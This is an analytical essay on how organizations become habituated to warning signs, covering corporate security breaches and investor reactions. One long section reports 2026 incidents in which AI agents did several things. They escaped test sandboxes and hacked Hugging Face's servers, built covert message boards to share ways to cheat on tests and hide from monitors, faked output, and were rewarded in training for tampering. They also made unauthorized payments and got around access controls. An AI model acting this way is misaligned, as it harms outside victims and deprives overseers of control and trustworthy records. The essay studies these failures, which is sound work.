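An exception is permission to depart from a security rule, usually for a good reason and often for a limited time. During the COVID-19 pandemic, T-Mobile allowed remote access to an application that its sales staff used, to keep the business running. The application was still open to remote access in early 2023, when attackers got in with passwords they had stolen from several dozen retail employees. T-Mobile noticed because more customers than usual complained that somebody had moved their phone numbers to another carrier. These details come from *In the Matter of T-Mobile US, Inc* (2024), the order in which the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, settled its investigations of the company.

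Opening the application was reasonable in 2020. A crisis makes it obvious when to grant such an exception, but not when to end it. By the time the crisis is over, people have arranged their work around the exception, and whoever proposes ending it has to justify the disruption.

Companies also keep registers of accepted risks, which list known weaknesses they have decided not to fix, or not yet. A good entry gives a reason, a responsible manager and a review date. These registers are sensible because no company can fix everything, and a written decision is easier to challenge than an unwritten habit. But once a weakness is listed, people treat it as a matter already decided instead of a problem to solve. NASA's "accepted risk" label for the foam had much the same effect.

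Washington State's lawsuit over T-Mobile's 2021 breach alleges that the company knew the risks and "decided to accept the risks rather than adequately implement safeguards", according to the complaint as quoted in MLex's *Washington AG sues T-Mobile over 2021 data breach that exposed personal information* (2025). The Washington State Office of the Attorney General also alleges that T-Mobile had known about some of its weaknesses for years, protected some sensitive accounts with obvious passwords, and learned of the breach only when an anonymous outsider reported that the data was for sale. No court had tested these claims when the state filed them, and T-Mobile disputed in the federal settlement that its security had broken any standard then in force. The FCC does agree that the intruder guessed the passwords of several servers, after first getting into a test environment by imitating a legitimate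 connection to a piece of telecom equipment. The intruder eventually reached backup copies of customer databases.

The settlement covers four breaches in all, and describes them as varied in nature and method:

| Breach | How the attackers got in |
|---|---|
| 2021, customer databases | Imitated a legitimate connection, then guessed passwords |
| Late 2022, platform for companies that resell T-Mobile's service | Took over one employee's phone number and tricked another employee with a phishing message, among other methods |
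| Early 2023, sales application | Used employees' passwords, probably obtained by phishing |
| Discovered January 2023, customer account data | Sent queries through an interface with wrongly set permissions |

A company that investigates these breaches one at a time can truthfully report four different causes and four different repairs. But three of the four involved passwords or other login credentials. Whether that makes them one recurring failure depends on how broadly one describes the cause, and a broad enough description would make almost any two breaches look alike. The settlement requires a login method that resists phishing, which would probably have made at least two of the breaches harder to carry out. According to Compliance Week, T-Mobile had also suffered several smaller breaches since 2018.

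After the first large breach, in August 2021, T-Mobile hired outside security experts and began a multi-year program of improvements, so the later breaches do not show that it ignored the first. The attackers of 2022 and 2023 may have found weaknesses that the program had not yet reached or never would have. Either way, the FCC called the investments that the settlement required "long overdue".

The settlement requires T-Mobile to check whether each exception to its rules for separating parts of its network is still necessary and whether the risk is still acceptable. Its risk policy must specify who may accept a serious security risk, with more formal approval for larger risks, and the company must keep monitoring the risks it has accepted. These terms are meant to keep exceptions and accepted risks from being forgotten, but a company could follow them and still accept too much risk. The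 requirements expire after three years.

### Alerts that staff learn to skip

In 2013, security software at Target, a large US retailer, detected intruders in the company's network. On November 30, the attackers installed a program for moving stolen card data out of the network, which set off an urgent alert. Updated versions set off more alerts around December 2, when the data began to leave. Target's antivirus software had flagged the same server a few days earlier. The security team did not react, and the attackers took the details of about 40 million payment cards. Target learned of the theft from the Justice Department on December 12. This account comes from the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which the committee's staff based on press reports and outside analyses before Target had finished its own investigation.

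The team may have had understandable reasons for doing nothing. The alert had only the generic name "malware.binary", and the committee's staff thought the team could have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms often. The software could have deleted the program automatically, but Target had not allowed it to. That choice is also understandable, because a tool that sometimes mistakes harmless files for malware can disrupt business by deleting them. And in September an outside assessor had certified that Target met the card industry's security standards, which gave managers a recent reason to feel reassured.

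Visa, however, had published two warnings that year about attacks on retailers with the type of malware that Target later found on its payment terminals. The Wall Street Journal reported that Target's own security staff had expressed misgivings about weaknesses in the payment system. The Senate Commerce Committee could not establish whether Target had done anything about them. Target's finance chief, John Mulligan, told senators that the company was asking, with hindsight, whether different judgments might have led to different outcomes, according to Advisen (2014).

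Skipping alerts can be a mistake even when nearly all of them are false. Suppose that one urgent alert in 1,000 signals a real attack and that an analyst needs half an hour to check each alert. Finding one attack then takes about 500 hours of work, which is worthwhile if the attack could expose 40 million cards. But an analyst who skips every alert will be right 999 times out of 1,000, and may go for months without any sign that this is a bad policy. The analyst may be correct that the next alert is probably false, but can't learn from false alerts how much damage a real attack would do.

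The State Department discovered the Microsoft intrusion because it handled a similar alert differently. Its security staff had written a rule, known internally as "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual mailbox access. The rule had produced false positives before, and the activity it flagged in June 2023 could have been normal. The staff investigated anyway and, on the day the alerts appeared, contacted Microsoft, which had not noticed the intrusion.

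One plausible reason for the difference is that State's staff had written the rule themselves and knew what it was meant to catch, whereas Target's team received a generic warning from a commercial product. Nobody has compared the two teams closely enough to confirm this. State also had the premium license that Microsoft required for access to the log the rule depended on. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, British victims of the same hackers did not have such logs.

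### Backups that nobody tested

GitLab, which hosts software projects for programmers, lost data on January 31, 2017, even though it had four ways of copying its data. An engineer was trying to repair a spare database server and deleted the data on the main server by mistake. The engineer stopped the deletion after a second or two, but about 300 gigabytes were gone. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes the state of the copies that day:

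| Method | Main purpose | State on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Daily database backup | Restoring lost data | No backups existed |
| Snapshots of whole disks | Recovering from a disk failure | Not enabled for the database servers |
| Continuous copying to a spare server | Taking over if the main server failed | Broken, and the spare server was already empty |
| Daily snapshot for the test environment | Giving engineers realistic data to test with | Working |

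GitLab's daily backups had failed because the backup program was older than the database version. Each failure triggered an email, but the receiving mail server rejected these emails because they weren't properly authenticated. According to the first notes that GitLab (2017) published about the outage, one engineer had not yet been able to work out where the backups were stored.

GitLab's staff never heard that backups were failing, so they assumed the backups worked rather than growing used to the failures. At Target, by contrast, staff received warnings and did not act on them. GitLab's problem may be harder to guard against, because a working backup and one that fails without anyone being notified look the same until someone tries to restore the data, and nobody at GitLab was responsible for doing that.

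Having several backup methods also made each one seem less important. GitLab had left disk snapshots off for the database servers because it assumed its other backups were sufficient, and because restoring a snapshot could be very slow, in one case taking more than a week. That was a reasonable decision if the other backups existed. Engineers also found that the database allowed up to 8,000 simultaneous connections, a limit GitLab considered far too high. It had caused no trouble for almost a year and became a problem only when they had to restart the database during the emergency.

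The loss was smaller than it might have been, partly by luck. About six hours before the deletion, an engineer had made an extra snapshot for the test environment, to test a way of spreading the database's load. GitLab restored the service from that snapshot and lost about six hours of changes, including roughly 5,000 projects and 700 new user accounts. The previous automatic snapshot was almost 24 hours old. The recovery took about 18 hours because the test environment ran on slow disks, which GitLab had chosen to save money.

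### What happens after the recovery

The pressure to understand what went wrong eases once a service is running again, and an explanation can reduce it further, even a wrong one. On September 6, 2023, Microsoft announced that it had concluded its technical investigation of the stolen key and that the hackers had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. Soon afterwards, Microsoft realized that it had found no crash dump containing the key. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board this in November but did not correct its public statement until March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it.

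Microsoft's staff were still investigating the theft and had drawn up 46 hypotheses about it. But for six months, customers had an account that made the theft look like an unlucky accident with a known cause. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

GitLab did more to keep its failure visible. Its post-mortem, published ten days after the deletion, linked to a list of 15 pieces of work, including automatic tests of whether backups could be restored and an owner for "data durability". By then GitLab had already started taking database snapshots hourly instead of daily and had set up a public page showing the state of its backups. It pointed out that the latest daily backup was three days old, because it had suspended those backups while it rebuilt its spare servers. According to Increment, GitLab also changed its on-call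 instructions to have engineers livestream the response to every serious outage. These were sensible responses to the specific causes of the failure, but plans made ten days after a disaster are weak evidence about habits years later, as NASA's reforms after Challenger showed.

Microsoft's response was far larger. Within weeks, it had revoked the stolen key and fixed the flaw in business email. It then expanded its security work under a program called the Secure Future Initiative (SFI). By April 2025, this work had taken the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025) reports that the program had 28 objectives. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and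 twelve as having made significant progress. If the program still had 28 objectives, the other ten had not reached any of these stages.

Figures like these show that Microsoft took the intrusion seriously. They measure effort and progress against Microsoft's own targets, so they don't show whether another postponed repair would now be found sooner. The Board had suggested that Microsoft consider giving new features lower priority until it had made substantial security improvements. In *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, the journalist Thurrott thought the company was sincere about doing better but rejected its claim that this was the largest security effort in history. Microsoft had stopped developing its core software during a security drive about 22 years earlier, but did not do so this time.

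Repeated failure can also make organizations more reliable, as the record of rocket launches suggests. When a rocket explodes, its engineers have to find out why. Companies can recover quickly from many computing failures, which is good for customers but gives engineers less reason to look for the cause.

AI may strengthen this effect. Boris Tane, who has founded a company based on the idea, proposes that AI agents should respond to outages first and call a person only when they meet something new. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects some teams to do this and the agents to fix many problems. Hochstein worries about the complicated outage that the agents can't fix and make worse by trying, so that engineers have to untangle both the original fault and the agents' attempted repairs. If that forecast is right, the engineers may also have seen few of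 the smaller, earlier outages, because the agents fixed them.

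## How AI developers handled early signs of agent misbehavior in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. People at OpenAI had noticed related behavior at least three times in the previous seven weeks. One team saw an agent using an improvised message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On-call staff traced a security alert to the agents and let the test continue. Responders then repaired a server that agents had taken over, and testing resumed two days later.

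The dates come from a technical report that OpenAI published that August and from the accompanying summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Both are the company's own account of its failure, although the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings.

### Signals before the intrusion

The tests measured how well AI models can hack. In ExploitGym, the evaluation at the center of the incident, an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text. To measure its models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking, and it relied on the sandbox to contain them. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents could all reach an internal server that supplied software packages and was connected to the internet.

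On May 12, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note on the package server asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so the server became a message board. By May 26, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the server. That day, agents in unrelated research used login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed to write to Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July intrusion, but the May episode looks like a precursor because agents again used exposed credentials against Hugging Face in July. The table lists what staff and monitoring tools detected from late May until OpenAI recognized the intrusion.

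| Date | What staff or monitoring tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, and on-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
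| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the package server | Staff took the server offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it, and tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff stopped ExploitGym and, on July 20, connected the activity to Hugging Face |

The June 27 alert was probably the best opportunity to intervene. The responders correctly identified the test involved and understood that agents were using the package server both to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI has not explained why its staff thought the test could continue. One plausible reason is that ExploitGym exists to make agents hack, so hostile-looking traffic from it seems normal. Unlike Target's security team, which did not react to its alerts in 2013, OpenAI's staff investigated. However,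 finding the source of the traffic may have reassured them when they still needed to ask whether that traffic should have been possible.

The response on July 5 was much stronger. Staff blocked the route agents had used to gain control, removed a password that many agents shared, and told the maker of the server software about the flaw. Rebuilding the server erased the message board as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the existence of the board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Yet one team had seen the board in late May, and responders had traced an alert to it eight days before the July 5 response. Without that information, the event looked like a server flaw that a security team could fix and close.

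Agents were back on the internet on July 8, the day after tests resumed, and had a new message board running that afternoon. The model behind most of the attack had been in training while the first board existed. OpenAI found that training had rewarded this kind of improvised communication, which probably made the agents more likely to think of it later. The repair removed the messages but not what the model had learned. NASA did not have this problem with its O-rings, which could not learn from earlier flights.

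Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and copied some private data. Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. The July 19 alert concerned OpenAI's own network, where agents had by then gained administrator access to a computing cluster. OpenAI staff connected the agents to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in.

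OpenAI disclosed its role the following day. In its first public account, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This accurately describes the July 19 alert, but that alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and three days after Hugging Face announced it.

### What could have triggered an earlier response

In its August technical report, OpenAI wrote that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its summary, also from August, it wrote that they "should have". The word "should" is a concession that the staff who saw the signals had enough information to act on, or at least to pass on.

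According to the summary, OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a task, but did not run them on these evaluations. There was plenty for them to detect, because agents wrote openly that attacking an outside company was beyond their task. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This may be optimistic, since OpenAI had improved its monitoring for exactly this kind of behavior after studying the incident. Even if the estimate is right, the alert would have given staff far less time than the two weeks they had after June 27.

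Stopping the one test that caused the June 27 alert would probably not have prevented the intrusion, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that began in July. Somebody would have had to suspend all such tests until OpenAI understood the message board, which is a lot to ask of on-call staff. The June 27 test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Thiokol's engineers faced a similar default before the Challenger launch, when they had to show that launching was unsafe. OpenAI's plan includes clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who may stop a run. It also returns the burden of proof to those who want to continue after the most severe alerts, since responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

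### What METR left out

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the attack at OpenAI's invitation. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organization, worked at OpenAI for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

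The investigation can say little about missed signals. OpenAI set its period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts that METR reviewed dated from July 7 or later. The following were out of scope:

- the message boards that agents had used in training since May
- the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- OpenAI's investigation and its planned remedies
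- how the behavior arose in training
- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern

METR therefore neither confirmed nor disputed the history in the table above. It did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication either.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR stood by its findings but acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some judgment calls in drafting. David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, told Fortune that groups like METR depend on the companies they investigate for access.

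METR's findings are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's on one point. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some faked output, because agents had learned to disguise some of their actions. The fakes METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out that it had missed better ones. OpenAI wrote that no such attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately use. Both findings can be true only if METR read a different record from the one the monitors use. This matters for future warnings because monitors that rely on faked records could miss misbehavior.

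### The German wiki

For about two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board. They made more than 15,000 edits, sharing tips on how to cheat on tests and hide from human monitors. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it in September (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that did not fully address the claim about executives.

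It is unclear how OpenAI learned of the wiki. According to The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*, two outside researchers found the edits by searching the internet. But they also noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected to OpenAI came to the site, which they took as a sign that staff had found the agents and shut them down. If so, OpenAI stopped the behavior without disclosing it.

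OpenAI said the wiki activity was a kind of misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) that it had already documented. According to SiliconANGLE, the Hugging Face intrusion had gone through a conventional incident response, whereas the wiki activity reminded OpenAI of behavior already described in its research on coding agents and its safety notes for the GPT-5.6 models. TechRadar quoted the company as saying that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, including examples "that don't look like traditional security incidents".

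This is the closest parallel in the record to NASA's "in-family" category for foam damage. In both cases, an organization gave a new event less attention because it resembled familiar ones. NASA used that resemblance to decide whether to keep flying, while OpenAI seems to have used it mainly to decide whether to tell anyone. OpenAI did lack a reporting standard to follow, but the delay kept outsiders from comparing the wiki with the Hugging Face attack weeks sooner and seeing that agents in both cases had built a message board to cheat on tests.

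### Other incidents and how to count them

OpenAI began publishing further cases in mid-September. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's disclosure page listed 19 cases by October 16, the earliest from January and most from May or June. The four most recently disclosed cases all dated from June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. In one, a model used a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made an unauthorized payment. In another, which OpenAI rated critical, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds.

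The hospital case also shows how an automated check can miss a warning sign. OpenAI used a second model to grade the agent's work, but this grader did not consistently flag the unauthorized access and marked some of the responses correct. During training, a good grade for such a response makes the behavior more likely next time. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks this may be how the Hugging Face attack happened. OpenAI's own review partly supports this explanation. It found examples in which agents had cheated or tampered with their environment during training and earned a reward for it, and such tampering became more frequent over a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack.

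Other developers had similar problems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta had said their models hacked real systems in tests before release. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. Problems also arose in a hacking test that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran with live internet access. OpenAI reported that two of the 19 events identified in that test involved its own GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another lab's models.

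METR also keeps a public list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which leaves out tests designed to elicit misbehavior. It includes far more cases from Anthropic than from OpenAI, but this is weak evidence of whose models behave worse. The Anthropic cases come from system cards, the documents a developer publishes about a new model, so a company that describes more incidents there gets a longer entry.

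The largest figure comes from Axios. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The sources were anonymous. The published counts differ so much because they measure different things:

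| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Forlini | Cases on OpenAI's disclosure page, January to October 2026 | 19 |
| METR | Cases from company publications or shared anonymously, excluding tests designed to elicit misbehavior | 21 from Anthropic, 3 from OpenAI, 2 anonymous |
| OpenAI | Events in one UK hacking test | 19 |
| Mills | Episodes under investigation, in tests and in the real world, whether or not the attempt succeeded | Tens of thousands |

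Some episodes in the Axios total come from red-teaming, in which a company tries to make its own model misbehave to find weaknesses. A developer that did more red-teaming would find more episodes, and its models might be safer for it. The total also includes failed attempts, and most of the episodes are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Other episodes happened in the real world. In the days before the Axios article, OpenAI and outside researchers disclosed that OpenAI's agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online, breached an Australian government website and tried to hack other sites, including some of the US government's. Nobody has published how many episodes fall into each group, so although investigators clearly have many to sort through, the total can't be used to work out how often agents break their limits in ordinary use.

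According to the same article, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of test runs in adversarial experiments where it could not complete the task without escaping. The figure counts attempts, whether or not they succeeded, and does not show how often the model would try to escape during a task it could solve inside the sandbox. The rate therefore can't be applied to all of Anthropic's test runs, most of which presumably don't put the model in that position.

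However, developers can create those conditions by accident. Before the Hugging Face incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and its creators believe some tasks may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board. A low rate can also produce many escape attempts when there are many tests. If a developer unknowingly gave agents 100,000 impossible tasks and the 1.5% rate held, it should expect about 1,500 attempts.

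### Habituation or poor monitoring?

Much of the 2026 record consists of failures to detect misbehavior. Agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's package server on June 26, and staff did not discover it for nine days. OpenAI learned of three of the June cases it published in October only when it reviewed old records. People cannot get used to warnings they never receive, so these cases resemble GitLab's failing backups more than NASA's foam strikes. The choice not to monitor the hacking tests could still reflect complacency, but OpenAI gives the more ordinary explanation that it had concentrated its monitoring on employees' use of coding agents rather than on research.

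There may also have been deliberate interference with monitoring. Reuters reported, in a passage quoted by Platformer, that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests of OpenAI's models. The claim came from one unnamed person, and Reuters could not establish a link to the Hugging Face attack.

The late-May sighting and the responders' findings of June 27 fit structural secrecy better. Some people at the company had the relevant facts, but the leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not. A research team may see an agent's odd behavior as a research matter, while a security team looks for intruders and broken servers. OpenAI similarly concluded that such behavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognizing it can take specialists from several teams.

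In the remaining cases, somebody saw the behavior and judged it ordinary. The wiki is one example, and the June 27 alert is another if the on-call staff thought that agents were merely cheating on a hacking test. OpenAI describes cheating as a long-standing problem that is present in all current frontier language models, and points out that finding a shortcut is sometimes exactly what a developer wants. This makes it easy to group a serious case with hundreds of trivial ones. The agents in the attack were trying to cheat on a test, so it was correct to label their behavior as cheating, but nobody could tell from that label how far they would go.

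These events do not yet match the shuttle pattern. Vaughan's cycle includes an official decision to accept the risk, which then becomes the standard for the next case, and OpenAI's account describes no such decision. OpenAI's responses also grew stronger. It let the test continue in June, took a server offline and rebuilt it in early July, and shut down the whole evaluation on July 20. This escalation counts against habituation as defined here, although eight weeks is a short time in which to look for it.

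The habituation could have happened earlier. In July 2026 a post on the AI blog thezvi argued that "we have become numb to all this", meaning that people expect models to be misaligned and respond only when this gets in the way of a planned release. The same post praised OpenAI for pausing the internal use of a model to build new safeguards, which doesn't fit that claim. Testing the claim would require comparing how developers responded to the first agents that cheated or left their sandboxes with how they responded to similar cases in 2026. The documents on the Hugging Face incident don't contain enough information for that comparison. They also don't report how many other alerts OpenAI's responders handled that summer. Overlooking the importance of one alert would be hard to excuse if there were only five, but much easier to understand if there were 5,000.

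What happens next may depend more on whether developers dismiss an incident as unlikely to recur, as Thiokol did with the cold-weather O-ring damage. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events", and according to Mills, some people at the company see it as a one-off. The tests did combine unusual conditions, including a very persistent model that OpenAI never intended to release. But some of those conditions had already occurred together on the wiki, where agents also found each other and cooperated to cheat. In its summary, OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", a limited failure that gives evidence of a larger danger. That is a reason to worry more about the next test, which conflicts with treating the attack as an outlier.

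### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had taken part in the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

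OpenAI said an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not publish the details. These statements appear in Forlini and in Chan's (2026) Associated Press story, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

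The three researchers dispute this. Korbak reported being told, only verbally, that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. Wang said OpenAI had cited access to an executive's email. According to Wang, the company had granted that access for recruiting, and Wang had later asked the IT department to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about how well OpenAI can monitor its Astra model, and wrote that communications about the firings were making colleagues "afraid to speak" up. They also feared that OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending or restricting its work with METR.

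Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without the details, and both could be partly right. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce that rule selectively. Whichever account is right, other employees have reason to share less if they cannot tell which contact with an outside investigator is permitted and which would be a breach of trust. So far, the evidence that employees have shared less comes mainly from three people with a stake in the dispute.

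The firings cannot explain the missed signals of May and June, because they came months later. OpenAI's account of those months also mentions nobody who argued for stopping the tests and was overruled, as Thiokol's engineers were when they argued against launching Challenger. People seem to have either not recognized the importance of what they saw or not passed it on. Fear of being fired would make that problem worse, because employees who are unsure whether something matters have the least reason to take a risk by mentioning it. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues about two weeks before the firings.

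## What customers and investors do after a failure

After most data breaches, neither customers nor investors do much for long. The company's shares fall by a fraction of a percent on average, and much of the business it loses comes back within months. If more customers left for good and more investors sold, neglecting security could hurt a company financially even without a regulator stepping in.

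Investors may react weakly to a breach because they have learned, correctly, that breaches cost companies little, rather than because they have become habituated. They could still be ignoring large losses to everyone else.

### How an event study works

Share prices move every day, so a fall after a breach may have nothing to do with the breach. An event study estimates how the share would have moved without the news and subtracts that from what happened:

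abnormal return = actual return − predicted return

In the simplest version, the predicted return is α + β × the market's return. Researchers estimate α and β from the share's earlier returns, and β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market. Suppose α is zero, β is 1.2, and on the day of the news the market falls 1% and the share falls 1.5%. The model predicts a fall of 1.2%, so the abnormal return is −0.3%. For a company worth $10 billion, the news cost shareholders about $30 million of the $150 million they lost that day.

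Researchers usually add up abnormal returns over several days to include early reactions to leaked news and slow reactions to the announcement. They then average over many companies so that the effects of unrelated news tend to cancel out. The 3% rise in Facebook's shares after the 2021 leak was a raw return for one company, so it is poor evidence that investors didn't care.

### How far shares fall after a breach

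*The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) covers 776 news reports of cyberattacks on US-listed companies from 2012 to 2022. The average abnormal return was −0.15% on the day of the report and −0.30% over the three days around it. Over 11 or 21 days, the average was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The estimated average first-day loss of $309 million per company comes from multiplying 0.15% by the companies' average market value of $206 billion. This probably overstates the usual loss, because a few very large companies raise the average value, and the shares of large companies hardly reacted. When widely read media reported an attack, shares in smaller companies fell 0.79% over three days, while shares in larger ones fell only 0.06%.

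The share-price results for individual companies ranged from a fall of 28% to a rise of 33%, with a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points. Because the results vary so much, researchers need about 640 breaches to clearly distinguish an average fall of 0.3% from zero. For a single company, the fall would have to be nearly 8% to be as clear.

Other researchers also find that shares fall at first, though by different amounts. Akyildirim, Conlon and colleagues (2023), in *HACKED*, used an international sample that included privacy violations as well as attacks. Tosun (2021), in *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, compared companies that had suffered a first major breach with similar companies that had not. Schneier (2018), in *Security Breaches Don't Affect Stock Price*, quoted results by Russell Lange and Eric Burger, who compared breached companies with others in their industries.

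| Study | Sample | Average fall | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali | 776 reports, US, 2012–2022 | 0.30% over three days | No clear effect over 11 days |
| Akyildirim and colleagues | 1,716 events, many countries, 2011–2022 | 0.24% by the next day | Back to normal after about ten days |
| Tosun | 58 first breaches, US, 2004–2019 | About 2% over three days | No clear effect after one, three or five years |
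| Lange and Burger, quoted by Schneier | Breached companies and their industries | 1.13% in three days | Gone by day 14 |

The evidence for a full recovery is weaker than the last column suggests, because price movements unrelated to the failure add up over time. If events specific to each company typically move its shares by 30% in a year, the average for 58 companies is uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way after one year, so a permanent loss of 2% would be too small to detect.

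The averages also obscure the few breaches that do severe damage, so an investor who ignores breaches will usually be right but will occasionally lose a great deal. Equifax, a credit reporting agency, announced in September 2017 that hackers had reached the data of about 143 million people, and its shares fell 33% in two weeks. McGarry (2022), in *The Effect of Data Breaches on Share Prices*, examined breaches disclosed from 2007 to 2020 and found a significant negative effect overall, but a few extreme cases heavily influenced that result. The American Medical Collection Agency went bankrupt after a breach in that period.

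### Have investors stopped reacting?

*Revisiting the (disappearing) cost of data breach disclosures* (Charoen and Khern-am-nuai, 2024) argues that investors' reactions to these disclosures have faded. The study covered large US companies in the S&P 500 from 2013 to 2021 and found a significantly weaker reaction than researchers had reported in the previous decade. One of the older estimates, from 2009, was a loss of about 1% of market value.

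Other studies found that investors' reactions have instead grown stronger. Akyildirim and colleagues found no significant share price reaction before 2016 and a sharp fall in every year after that. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found larger falls after June 2015, when the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed a breach affecting more than 20 million people. They suggest that it made investors more aware of the danger.

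Much of the conflict probably comes from which breaches the researchers counted. The study by Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali and the one by Akyildirim and colleagues both used RepRisk, a database that draws on more than 150,000 public sources and so picks up many minor incidents. RepRisk gave its lowest severity rating to all but 18 of the 776 attacks in the US sample. Tosun kept only 58 confirmed major attacks from an initial 267 and found a much larger effect, even though the sample runs to 2019. Including minor incidents lowers the average reaction even if investors respond to a breach of a given severity as they did before.

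The choice of companies could also matter. If large companies' shares react least, a sample from the S&P 500 will show a weak reaction in any decade. But Tosun found that larger companies' shares fell more, so this explanation is uncertain.

The comparisons between periods are also uncertain. Only 81 of the 776 attacks happened before the personnel office's announcement. The average fall on the day an attack was reported was 0.08% before the announcement and 0.16% after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The slightly smaller reaction that Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali report for the years after COVID-19 arrived could also easily be due to chance. The results also depend on the length of the window, since the same attacks show a clear loss over three days and none over three weeks.

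Repeat victims should offer a better test of habituation, but the two studies that used RepRisk contradict each other:

| | First incident | Repeat incident |
|---|---|---|
| Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali | −0.79% | −0.14% |
| Akyildirim and colleagues | −0.16% | −0.29% |

The two studies use different samples, windows and statistical models, and the gap in the first row falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. RepRisk treats an issue as new if a company faces it for the first time in a particular place, so a "first" incident may not be the company's first breach. Most importantly, both studies compare one group of companies with another. A company that suffers many attacks may be larger or better known than one that suffers its first, and its shares might have reacted differently even to its first attack. Testing for habituation would require following the same companies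 through successive breaches.

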